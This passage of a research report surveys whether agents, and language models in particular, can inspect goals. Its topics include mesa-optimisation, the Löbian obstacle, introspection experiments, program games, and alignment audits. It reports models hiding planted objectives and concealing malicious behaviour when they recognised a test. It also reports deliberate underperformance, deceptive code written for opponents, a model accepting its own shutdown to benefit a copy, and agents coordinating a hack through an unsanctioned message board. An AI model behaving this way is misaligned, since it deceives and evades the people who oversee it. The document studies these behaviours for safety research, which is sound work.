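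Other criteria arise without anyone writing them. Training searches for network weights that do well on some measure, called the base objective, and it may find a network that itself runs a search. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. The network chooses between outputs using its own measure, the mesa-objective, which can be anything that led to good results during training.

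For example, suppose training rewards a network for reaching doors in a maze, and every door happens to be red. The network may learn to search for doors or for red things. An observer has the same difficulty telling which as with the mice and the yellow cheese, but here inspecting the inside of the network might reveal the answer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, to behave like a bottle cap, but that objective is as uninformative as Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever $\pi$ does.

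They also explain that a mesa-optimiser is a whole network that runs a search, not a small agent inside one. In this report, it counts as a part only when a larger system uses it, as when a robot's planner relies on a trained network to find routes. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. A network with many learned habits might consistently work toward one outcome without containing any scoring rule for an inspector to find.

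### A part that gains by convincing the whole

Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with two parts. One forms beliefs, and the other chooses actions and uses those beliefs to score how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, misleading the first may be its easiest way to score well. They concede that treating the parts as separate agents isn't very realistic. But a similar problem arises whenever a part's score depends on what the rest of the agent believes.

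Suppose a delivery robot has a planner and a trained route-finder. Each morning the route-finder proposes a route and reports whether it is clear. It always knows the answer, and 60% of the routes are clear. One way to train it is to score each report by how confident it leaves the planner that the route is clear, from 0 to 1. Another is to give 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. If the planner believes every report, the average scores are:

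| What the route-finder does | Scored by the planner's confidence | Scored by truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reports truthfully | 0.6 | 1 |
| Always reports "clear" | 1 | 0.6 |

The first method rewards the route-finder for being convincing. Once the planner detects that the report never changes, it will ignore the report and go back to 60% confidence, and the robot will have no information about its routes.

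The second method works only if the robot can find out the truth in some other way. If it learns what happened on a route only from the route-finder's own log, it is again scoring the route-finder for being convincing. Suppose the planner sends out a drone on a fraction $c$ of mornings, the drone exposes a false report with probability $d$, and exposure costs the route-finder $L$. Otherwise the first method applies. On a blocked route, the truth earns 0 and a false report earns $1 - cd(1+L)$ on average, so honesty pays when

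$$cd(1+L) \ge 1.$$

With $L = 4$ and a drone that is never fooled, checking one morning in five is enough. If the route-finder can hide the blockage from the drone nine times out of ten, even checking every morning isn't enough, and the penalty would have to rise from 4 to 9. Demski and Garrabrant call a design robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally capable. This design isn't, because it stops working if the route-finder improves and the drone doesn't.

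A different design removes some of the motive to deceive. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with a box inside it that issues rewards. An agent that aims to get high rewards from the box gains by tampering with it. The agent can instead predict the outcome of each plan and have the box score that outcome in advance. A plan to tamper with the box then scores badly, because the current box doesn't reward tampering. Demski and Garrabrant credit this idea to Daniel Dewey. Someone still has to specify which outcomes are good, and the predictions come from another part of the agent.

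### Whether an agent knows its parts better than an outsider does

An agent is in a good position to inspect its parts. It may be able to read every weight of the route-finder, whereas Bill may get only a fingerprint of Rose's program. It can reset the route-finder and run it a thousand times from the same state with small changes. The route-finder also passes on its results in a form the rest of the robot already uses, while an outsider has to work out what unlabelled numbers represent.

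Only the shared format depends on being the same agent. An outsider with a copy of the weights can also read and rerun them, perhaps with better tools. Rerunning has limits for both. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should only ever output 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs of a given length output 1 for a very long time and then output 0. To be certain from observation alone that a program will never output 0, an observer would have to watch it for as long as any program of that length can run before its first 0. That time grows faster than any computable function of the length.

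The inspector may also be untrustworthy. If the same kind of training produced the inspector and the route-finder, it may have selected the inspector for convincing reports too. A second inspector could check the first, but it may be untrustworthy as well, so the problem remains unless the chain of checks ends with a simple proof checker.

A part also cannot hold a complete model of the whole agent. Demski and Garrabrant make this point about an agent smaller than the world around it, and it applies equally to a part of an agent. An inspector with a million bits of memory has at most $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states. An agent with a billion bits has up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, so an enormous number of different agents would look the same to the inspector. The inspector can still examine one small part at a time, or check a single property such as a cap on offers, without modelling everything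 else.

A more serious worry is that the mechanism that reports on a choice may be separate from the one that made it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that position could have mattered. Their explanations were confident but wrong, even though they had as much access to themselves as a person can have.

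So an agent's advantage over an outsider seems to be mostly access and convenience. It doesn't give the agent's reports about itself any special authority.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even a flawless inspector would run into a problem if it used formal proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may take some action only after it has verified a statement $A$. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. Most of the paper's cases come from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

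The machine now knows that $A$ is provable. To conclude that $A$ is true, it needs the premise that if $A$ is provable, then $A$ is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove such a premise only for statements it can prove anyway. The machine therefore has to get the proof from the assistant and check it line by line, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

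The same thing can happen without an assistant. The machine may have a short proof that a proof of $A$ exists, when the proof itself is too long to write out. Here, and in the assistant's case, the designer can simply change the rules so that "$A$ is provable" also permits the action. Two of Weaver's other cases are harder:

- The machine needs to know that $A(n)$ is true for every number $n$. It has proved that each $A(n)$ is provable, but it can't combine these into a proof that they are all true.
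- The machine has proved "either $A$ is true, or $A$ is provable". Either would permit the action, but it can't prove which one holds.

The first would matter to an inspector trying to show that a part will behave well on every future occasion. For each occasion, it might know that a proof of good behavior exists, yet still be unable to conclude that the part will behave well on all of them.

A machine that uses a stronger system, with suitable extra axioms, can trust an assistant that reasons in Peano Arithmetic, but it still can't use those axioms to trust itself. Any successor it trusts in this way must use a weaker system, and the successor's own successor a weaker one still.

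An agent can still check a particular proof about a particular part, as in proof-carrying code. The obstacle arises when it wants to accept conclusions without seeing the proofs, which it must do to rely on a more capable part or on its own future reasoning.

Trusting one's future self without any reason isn't a good alternative. Demski and Garrabrant describe a procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task because it trusts its future self to do it. It reasons the same way every day, so the task never gets done.

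An agent's proofs about itself can also lead it to a bad decision. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about how much each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking $5 brings more than taking $10, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing".

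1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It doesn't take $10, so the second half has a false condition and counts as true, as in DIMCID's match against CooperateBot.
4. The agent can prove all this, so it can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$".
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable, and an agent that searches for long enough takes $5.

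The agent has complete access to its own code and makes no logical error, but it still takes the smaller sum.

### Proposed ways round the obstacle

Weaver's own solution replaces truth with a weaker notion by adding a predicate to the formal system that means "assertible", or rationally justified. If a statement holds, it is assertible, but the system has no axiom for inferring that an assertible statement is true. The system can then prove that everything provable in it is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. This handles both of the harder cases. If each $A(n)$ is provable, each is assertible, and an axiom then makes "every $A(n)$ is true" assertible. If $A$ is either true or provable, it is assertible.

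The designer still has to decide that an assertible statement is good enough to act on. Weaver gives a good reason to think it is by proving that, if the original system is sound, the extended one never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. But the machine can't use this result to infer that an assertible statement is true.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which much of game theory and computer science uses to model agents. These logics become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

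Another approach is for the agent to rely on probabilistic reasoning instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self. They sketch proofs that certain agents that follow updateless decision theory trust themselves in this sense. These agents choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they learned anything about their situation.

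If such an agent chooses all its actions at once, the result is almost trivial, because it has no later decision to trust. If it decides one step at a time, it can settle on a worse outcome than it could have reached. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and somebody erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it believes that its other press is red with probability $r$, red is worth $5r$ and green is worth $10(1-r)$, so it presses red whenever $r$ is above two thirds. It would do better to modify itself to always press green.

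The theorem for these agents assumes that no such trap exists. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's trust then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" about its own decisions. Their definition of trust also doesn't require the agent to detect a part's goals correctly, since the agent may have no wish to modify a part because it is wrong about what the part is aiming at.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that Löb's theorem may not apply to heuristic estimators either, which would revise their estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. It seems plausible that such an estimator could trust itself, but nobody has yet shown that one does.

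### Language models that describe their own dispositions

Language models can answer questions about themselves, so researchers can test self-inspection experimentally. A fluent answer is weak evidence of self-inspection, because the model may be imitating the many people who describe their thoughts in its training data.

In an early test, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and a second model to predict the first one's answers from records of its behaviour. On simple tasks, the first model's predictions were more accurate. It therefore had some information about its own behaviour that the second had not learned from the records, but this information was not about a goal.

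In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, without training them to describe the behaviour, and then asked them about it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran three of these experiments on openly available models:

| What the model learned to do | Example of a later question | Answers that matched the training |
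|---|---|---|
| Prefer risky gambles to safe ones | Does it prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Write insecure code | Is its code secure? | 85% |
| Get a user to say "ring" without saying it itself | Which word does it want the user to say? | 66% |
| Get a user to say "spring" in the same way | Which word does it want the user to say? | 56% |

They got these results by changing a single weight matrix in a very restricted way. For a 4,000 by 16,000 matrix, such a change has only 20,000 adjustable numbers instead of 64 million. Much more extensive training gave 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%.

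They then left the weights alone and added one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. The best vectors did as well as the restricted training or slightly better, with 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%. This suggests a simple explanation that involves no self-inspection. A constant push towards risk would make a model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would be accurate because the same push caused both the choices and the answer.

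The first two tasks therefore show that a model can describe its behaviour correctly, but not whether it has to introspect to do so. The word game comes closer to involving a goal, since the model tries to get the user to say the word. But a bias towards "ring" could both steer the conversation and produce the model's answer.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. A vector from one task produced matching answers on the other only about 10–22% of the time. The researchers suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" rather than have a unified self-awareness. That is possible, but the vectors may represent only the two dispositions, in which case they could look unrelated even if a single mechanism, unchanged by training, reported on both.

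### Detecting a planted concept

To test whether a model's report depends on its internal state, an experimenter can change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models:

1. He recorded the model's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference represents the concept.
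2. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.
3. On some trials he added the concept to the activations while the model read the question and answered. On others he added nothing.
4. A trial counted as a success if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, identified it correctly, and did so before mentioning the word.

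The last requirement excludes cases where the model says "dust" and then infers from its own words that something is odd. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice a thought.

A positive report is therefore good evidence of an injection, while the lack of one is very weak evidence against it. If the probability of an injection is 50% beforehand, the lack of a correct report lowers it only to about 44%. In one failure, the model denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept was the ocean, and it had influenced what the model wrote even though the model didn't report it.

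Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. Injections didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. He also let the model talk about any concept it liked after saying "no", so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect an injection. The model still succeeded in 9 of 50 trials. But when he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. He acknowledges that he hasn't directly shown that the model represents the fact that it is having a thought, which his definition of introspection requires.

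Later work suggests that a model may detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied any injection, but its internal layers contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts was present. Perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally likely.

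Results like these depend on what counts as detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar task, and its grading rules distinguish noticing a thought about a thing from claiming to detect the thing itself.

These experiments show some access to internal states, but a planted concept of dust is neither a goal nor a behaviour. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing access to intentions. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional.

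So the model's account of what it had intended depends on its earlier internal state, as genuine self-knowledge would. But the experimenter also made it claim an intention it never had. A part of an agent that could write to the same activations might be able to convince the other parts that they had made its choices.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

Researchers can also read a model's internal states without relying on its answers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate

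$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, and they average it over positions in a thousand texts. Combined with the model's usual conversion from final activations to words, $J_\ell$ gives a ranking of the words that a set of activations tends to make the model say, now or later.

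The model uses these representations for more than speech. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, it could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had difficulty with complex reasoning. The representations also revealed things the model hadn't said. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" showed that it had recognised the test, and removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that it had concealed. This could help detect an agent that imitates good behaviour whenever it thinks someone is watching.

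They also examined two models that had learned bad aims in training. In one that catered to the biases of the systems that scored it, the method found the words "reward" and "bias". In one that tended to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick". Of the experiments described here, this comes closest to detecting a goal. But the researchers, not the model, did the detecting, and they knew about the aims in advance. A word like "trick" may also describe what the model is doing without showing its goal.

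In its basic form, the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the model's processing takes place outside these representations. The method would miss a learned criterion that shaped the model's choices without ever becoming reportable.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) compares the findings with a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and it changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary isn't an independent replication.

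Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the representations the training had added largely undid the improvement. This is good evidence that the model reasons partly with the same representations it uses to report, which would give it one of the advantages of an insider. It also makes self-reports harder to use as a check, since training a model to describe itself differently can change what it describes.

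## Experiments with language models that inspect each other

Language models can read an opponent's program and write one in reply, so researchers can now run program games as well as prove theorems about them. In most of these experiments, each model sees the other's short program, written strategy or record of actions, but not the weights of the network that produced it.

### Reading an opponent's program

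In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Since a model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, they also tested one version without comments or meaningful class names and another with every name scrambled.

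| Model | Original code | Class names masked | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |

Mistral Small did worse than chance (50%) until it worked through the code step by step. Scrambling the names made little difference to the better models, so they weren't relying on names alone. They might still have recognised the structure of tit-for-tat, which appears in many textbooks.

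The best-scoring model misread about 29 of the 239 programs. Models made more mistakes on programs that use randomness, but some of those extra mistakes may be due to chance. A program that defects at random 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of never defecting in ten rounds, so even a perfect reader couldn't be sure of the right answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

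A more important limitation is that the people who wrote these programs had no reason to mislead a reader, so the benchmark leaves out the hardest cases. Also, anybody could answer the question by running the program for ten rounds, which is how the researchers got their answers.

### Writing programs for an opponent who will read them

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had two copies of the model Kimi K2 play each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Each program received the other's source code when it ran. Before writing its next program, each copy could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far.

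The researchers gave the copies one of three objectives in the prompt. They told some only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and a third group to use deception where it helped, including code that would mislead a reader. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of that colour.

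All three types generally scored best against a cooperative opponent. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. According to another model, GPT-4o, which classified the programs, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. One deceptive agent wrote a Coin Game program that listed its possible moves, simulated a greedy opponent's reply to each, and chose the move with the best result.

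These labels don't show that an opponent could have spotted the deception, because GPT-4o also read each agent's description of its strategy, which the opponent never saw. The players also weren't asked to work out each other's objectives.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. The models still reacted to each other, and GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But the models analyzed each other's code between stages, then wrote programs that responded mainly to moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs simplified into variants of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat doesn't need access to the opponent's code, so this cooperation is weak evidence for the kind of program equilibrium that can sustain cooperation in a single round.

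To see which objectives would survive in the long run, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread:

| Game | Where the population ended up |
|---|---|
| Coin Game | Only payoff maximisers, from every starting mix |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | All cooperative or all deceptive agents, depending on the starting mix |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria. That seems generous, because the simulation compares only three prompts, while a program equilibrium requires that no player could do better with any other program. The difference between the games may also reflect the model's training data. They acknowledge that published work on strategy may have influenced the programs, and the Coin Game has no solution as well known as tit-for-tat.

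An objective in a prompt is also much easier to study than one a model has learned in training. The researchers knew exactly which objective each agent had been given and could change it by editing a sentence. A learned goal might be less explicit and affect the model's choices even when the prompt specifies a different goal. The opponent can read the whole of a submitted program, but that program lasts for only one stage, and the network that wrote it can write a very different one for the next. Inspecting the code therefore reveals the current policy but not necessarily the goal behind it.

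### Strategies written in ordinary language

In Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, the strategies are short documents in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of a resource and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. The benefit of receiving $v$ units is $\ln(1+v)$, so 60 units are worth 4.11 and 30 are worth 3.43. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's benefit by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much.

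A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, acts as referee. It reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies for this recipient. Every strategy plays both roles against all nine, including itself:

| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Shares with (of 9) | Receives from (of 9) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
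| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Strategies that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Strategies that depend on the recipient in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
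| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous came second to last because three of the conditional strategies also took from it. Mirror, much like FairBot, needs only a prediction of how the recipient would treat it. Chivalry uses a prediction of how the recipient would treat someone who never retaliates, which is closer to a measure of the recipient's general disposition.

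The cooperation coalition punishes Generous for supporting exploiters, while Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. The coalition and Chivalry strategies therefore take from each other, although both are willing to cooperate and can read each other's documents in full. They understand each other well enough but disagree about how to treat a third party.

Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Under strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations settled on equal shares of Mirror, the coalition and the conditional cooperator. The rest settled on a group that included Chivalry and allowed Generous to survive. An all-Selfish population is also a Nash equilibrium, since no other strategy does better against Selfish than Selfish itself.

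Two features of the set-up favour cooperation. The first is that 30 units are worth more than half as much as 60, so sharing gives the recipient more than the sharer loses. Glass finds that Selfish takes over if 30 units are worth less than half as much. The second is that the referee chooses sharing when two Mirrors meet, although their documents leave the outcome open. In a similar case, it explained its choice partly by comparison with tit-for-tat, so the cooperation depends to some extent on how language models read this kind of text. They do at least read it consistently, as two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original referee on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

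Players in this game also don't need to check that the published strategy is the one that runs. The referee applies the document itself, so nobody can publish Mirror and then play Selfish.

### Comparison with hidden strategies

If the documents were secret, a dictator's rule couldn't affect how others treated its author, and keeping everything would always be worth 0.68 more. Glass compares his results with those of *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rather than testing this with a second tournament. In *CoopEval*, six language models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the others. When the models played once with no additional rules, all of them always defected.

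Glass suggests that models which defect against an opponent whose strategy they can't read may cooperate once they can read it, which would mean that some of the defection comes from a lack of information. This is plausible, but comparing Glass with CoopEval doesn't establish it. The models in CoopEval chose their own moves, while Glass's referee applied rules that somebody else had written, in a game with different payoffs. A proper test would have the same models play the same game, first with the strategies hidden and then with them visible.

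Tewolde and colleagues tested four other ways of supporting cooperation:

- Repetition lets players respond to a partner's earlier moves.
- Reputation gives them a new partner each round, along with a record of that partner's past games.
- Mediation lets them hand their move to a third party whose rule everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts let them agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

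Mediation and contracts worked best, while the cooperation that came from repetition fell sharply when partners changed. Neither mediation nor contracts require the players to find out what the others are like. In the running example, suppose Bill and Rose sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. Exploiting a cooperator now brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 1 instead of −1. Each player does better by cooperating, no matter what the other does, so Bill doesn't need to predict Rose's move.

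Selecting for higher individual payoffs also increased cooperation under these mechanisms. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of self-interest, so an observer who took their cooperation as a sign of goodwill would often have been wrong.

### Why a model cooperates

The same problem came up in the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which was very different from a program game. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated a hack over several days through an unsanctioned message board. The agents that appeared to sacrifice their own chances may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or expected agents like themselves to pursue the same ends.

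*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) proposes experiments to distinguish between such explanations. The basic method is to change something that should matter under one motive but not under another. For example, a model that cooperates only to earn a good reputation should become less generous when its choices are secret.

In their simulation, each model earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between packages of work that give different rewards to itself and another model. The prompt describes the other model in various ways, such as a copy, a model with similar goals, or one that spends its spare credits on video games. Three models behaved quite differently:

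| Model | When choices are secret | When future partners can see its choices | When told it is in an evaluation repeated many times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Values credits equally for itself and for copies or models with similar goals, and gives less weight to others | Gives others more credits and more of the tasks they prefer | Becomes much less generous |
| GLM 5.3 | Gives some weight to keeping any partner running | Becomes more generous to models unlike itself | Becomes less generous |
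| Claude Fable 5.1 | Values credits equally for itself and almost any partner | Changes little | Favours copies of itself |

When their choices are secret, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 both value a partner's credits as highly as their own if the partner has similar goals. Claude Fable 5.1 will also accept being shut down to benefit such a partner, which GPT-5.6 Sol almost never does. When the choices are public, concern for reputation affects GPT-5.6 Sol's choices but has little effect on Claude Fable 5.1's.

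In the last condition, the prompt defined success as a model's average credits over many simulations. A model that expected its copies to choose as it did therefore had a reason to cooperate with them. Only Claude Fable 5.1 behaved this way. The other two mostly tried to get more credits for themselves in the current round, so models don't automatically use their similarity in the way the theory of similarity-based cooperation would suggest.

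The wording of the prompt also mattered. Perrault and Wilder sometimes called an exact copy the model's "continuation" and sometimes a "fork", without changing the rest of the description. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Since both copies would be equally useful to it, Perrault and Wilder take the difference as evidence that it cares about the continuation for its own sake. The word may instead lead the model to treat the continuation as its own future self, so the choice could still be selfish. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that it isn't clear where an AI agent draws the line between itself and others.

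Reading the models' reasoning didn't settle the matter either. When GLM 5.3 changed its behaviour, its full reasoning usually mentioned the expected motive. Only summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning were available, and in several cases they barely mentioned the motive. GPT-5.6 Sol referred to the situation as a test or simulation in only 4 of 400 responses, although some of the prompts had explicitly said it was one. The fact that a model doesn't mention being tested is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't detected the test.

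Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can greatly alter what current models do. Their results describe behaviour in one artificial setting and may not reveal stable goals. The method should become more useful if future models have more lasting dispositions.

### Inferring a partner's goal from its actions

Other experiments test goal inference directly. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model a list of possible goals and a few of an agent's actions in a block-stacking puzzle. When the agent has only put block O on block R, the model rates all the goals equally, on the grounds that this could be a step towards many arrangements. When the agent has put A on S and then C on A, the model favours a goal in which C, A and S form the top of a stack. This is sensible Bayesian reasoning, but the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone and the correct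 goal is on the list.

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested goal inference during a shared task. A person and a robot build a structure out of nine pieces, and each knows only how it should look from their own side. A language model predicts what the person would do for each view they might have, and compares these predictions with what the person has done so far. The robot uses the resulting probabilities to plan its moves.

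The pairs needed fewer steps with this system than with the same robot without goal inference or with a robot trained by reinforcement learning. People also trusted the robot more. But only five people took part, and step counts and trust are indirect measures of whether the robot had identified the right goal. The person and the robot could also talk, and they shared the goal of a successful structure, so neither had a reason to hide anything.

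An agent's goal is easier to infer if the observer can also estimate what the agent believes. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network (not a language model) on simulated pedestrians, each walking to one of 24 destinations. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The network estimates preferences from ten earlier walks and beliefs from changes in five recent ones, then combines both estimates with the current walk to predict the destination.

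If a pedestrian stops visiting a café, the network can infer that the pedestrian thinks it is closed. A real person might have lost interest in coffee, but preferences never change in the simulation. The network also learned from examples labelled with the true preferences and beliefs. Doering and colleagues therefore don't claim that behaviour alone would be enough to identify preferences and beliefs.

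### Audits for planted objectives

In an alignment audit, investigators look for unintended behaviour in a model that may be hiding it. Researchers can test auditing methods by training a model to have a secret objective and asking other people to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that exploited flaws in how it was scored and had learned to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. These exercises need human teams, who can't repeat one once they know the answer.

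Sheshadri and colleagues therefore automated the process. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses, and an audit counted as successful if any of them was right. The average success rates were:

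| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of three ways to get around the usual chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three methods, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

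The three methods are giving the model plain text to continue, having it write the user's next message, and forcing its answer to begin with chosen words. They can reveal things the model has learned not to say as an assistant. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. That clue helped the investigator find the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

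Tools that gave access to the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. In one case, a tool found signs of programming tests, which were directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator didn't make the connection. A better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might make better use of the same evidence. The method for making models more honest often led them to confess to things they hadn't done.

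The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected success at least as much as the choice of tool. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% for those trained on conversations with the stronger kind. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best method overall, having the model continue plain text, reached 86.6% on the first group, perhaps partly because these models were reproducing their training documents rather than revealing an aim. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own.

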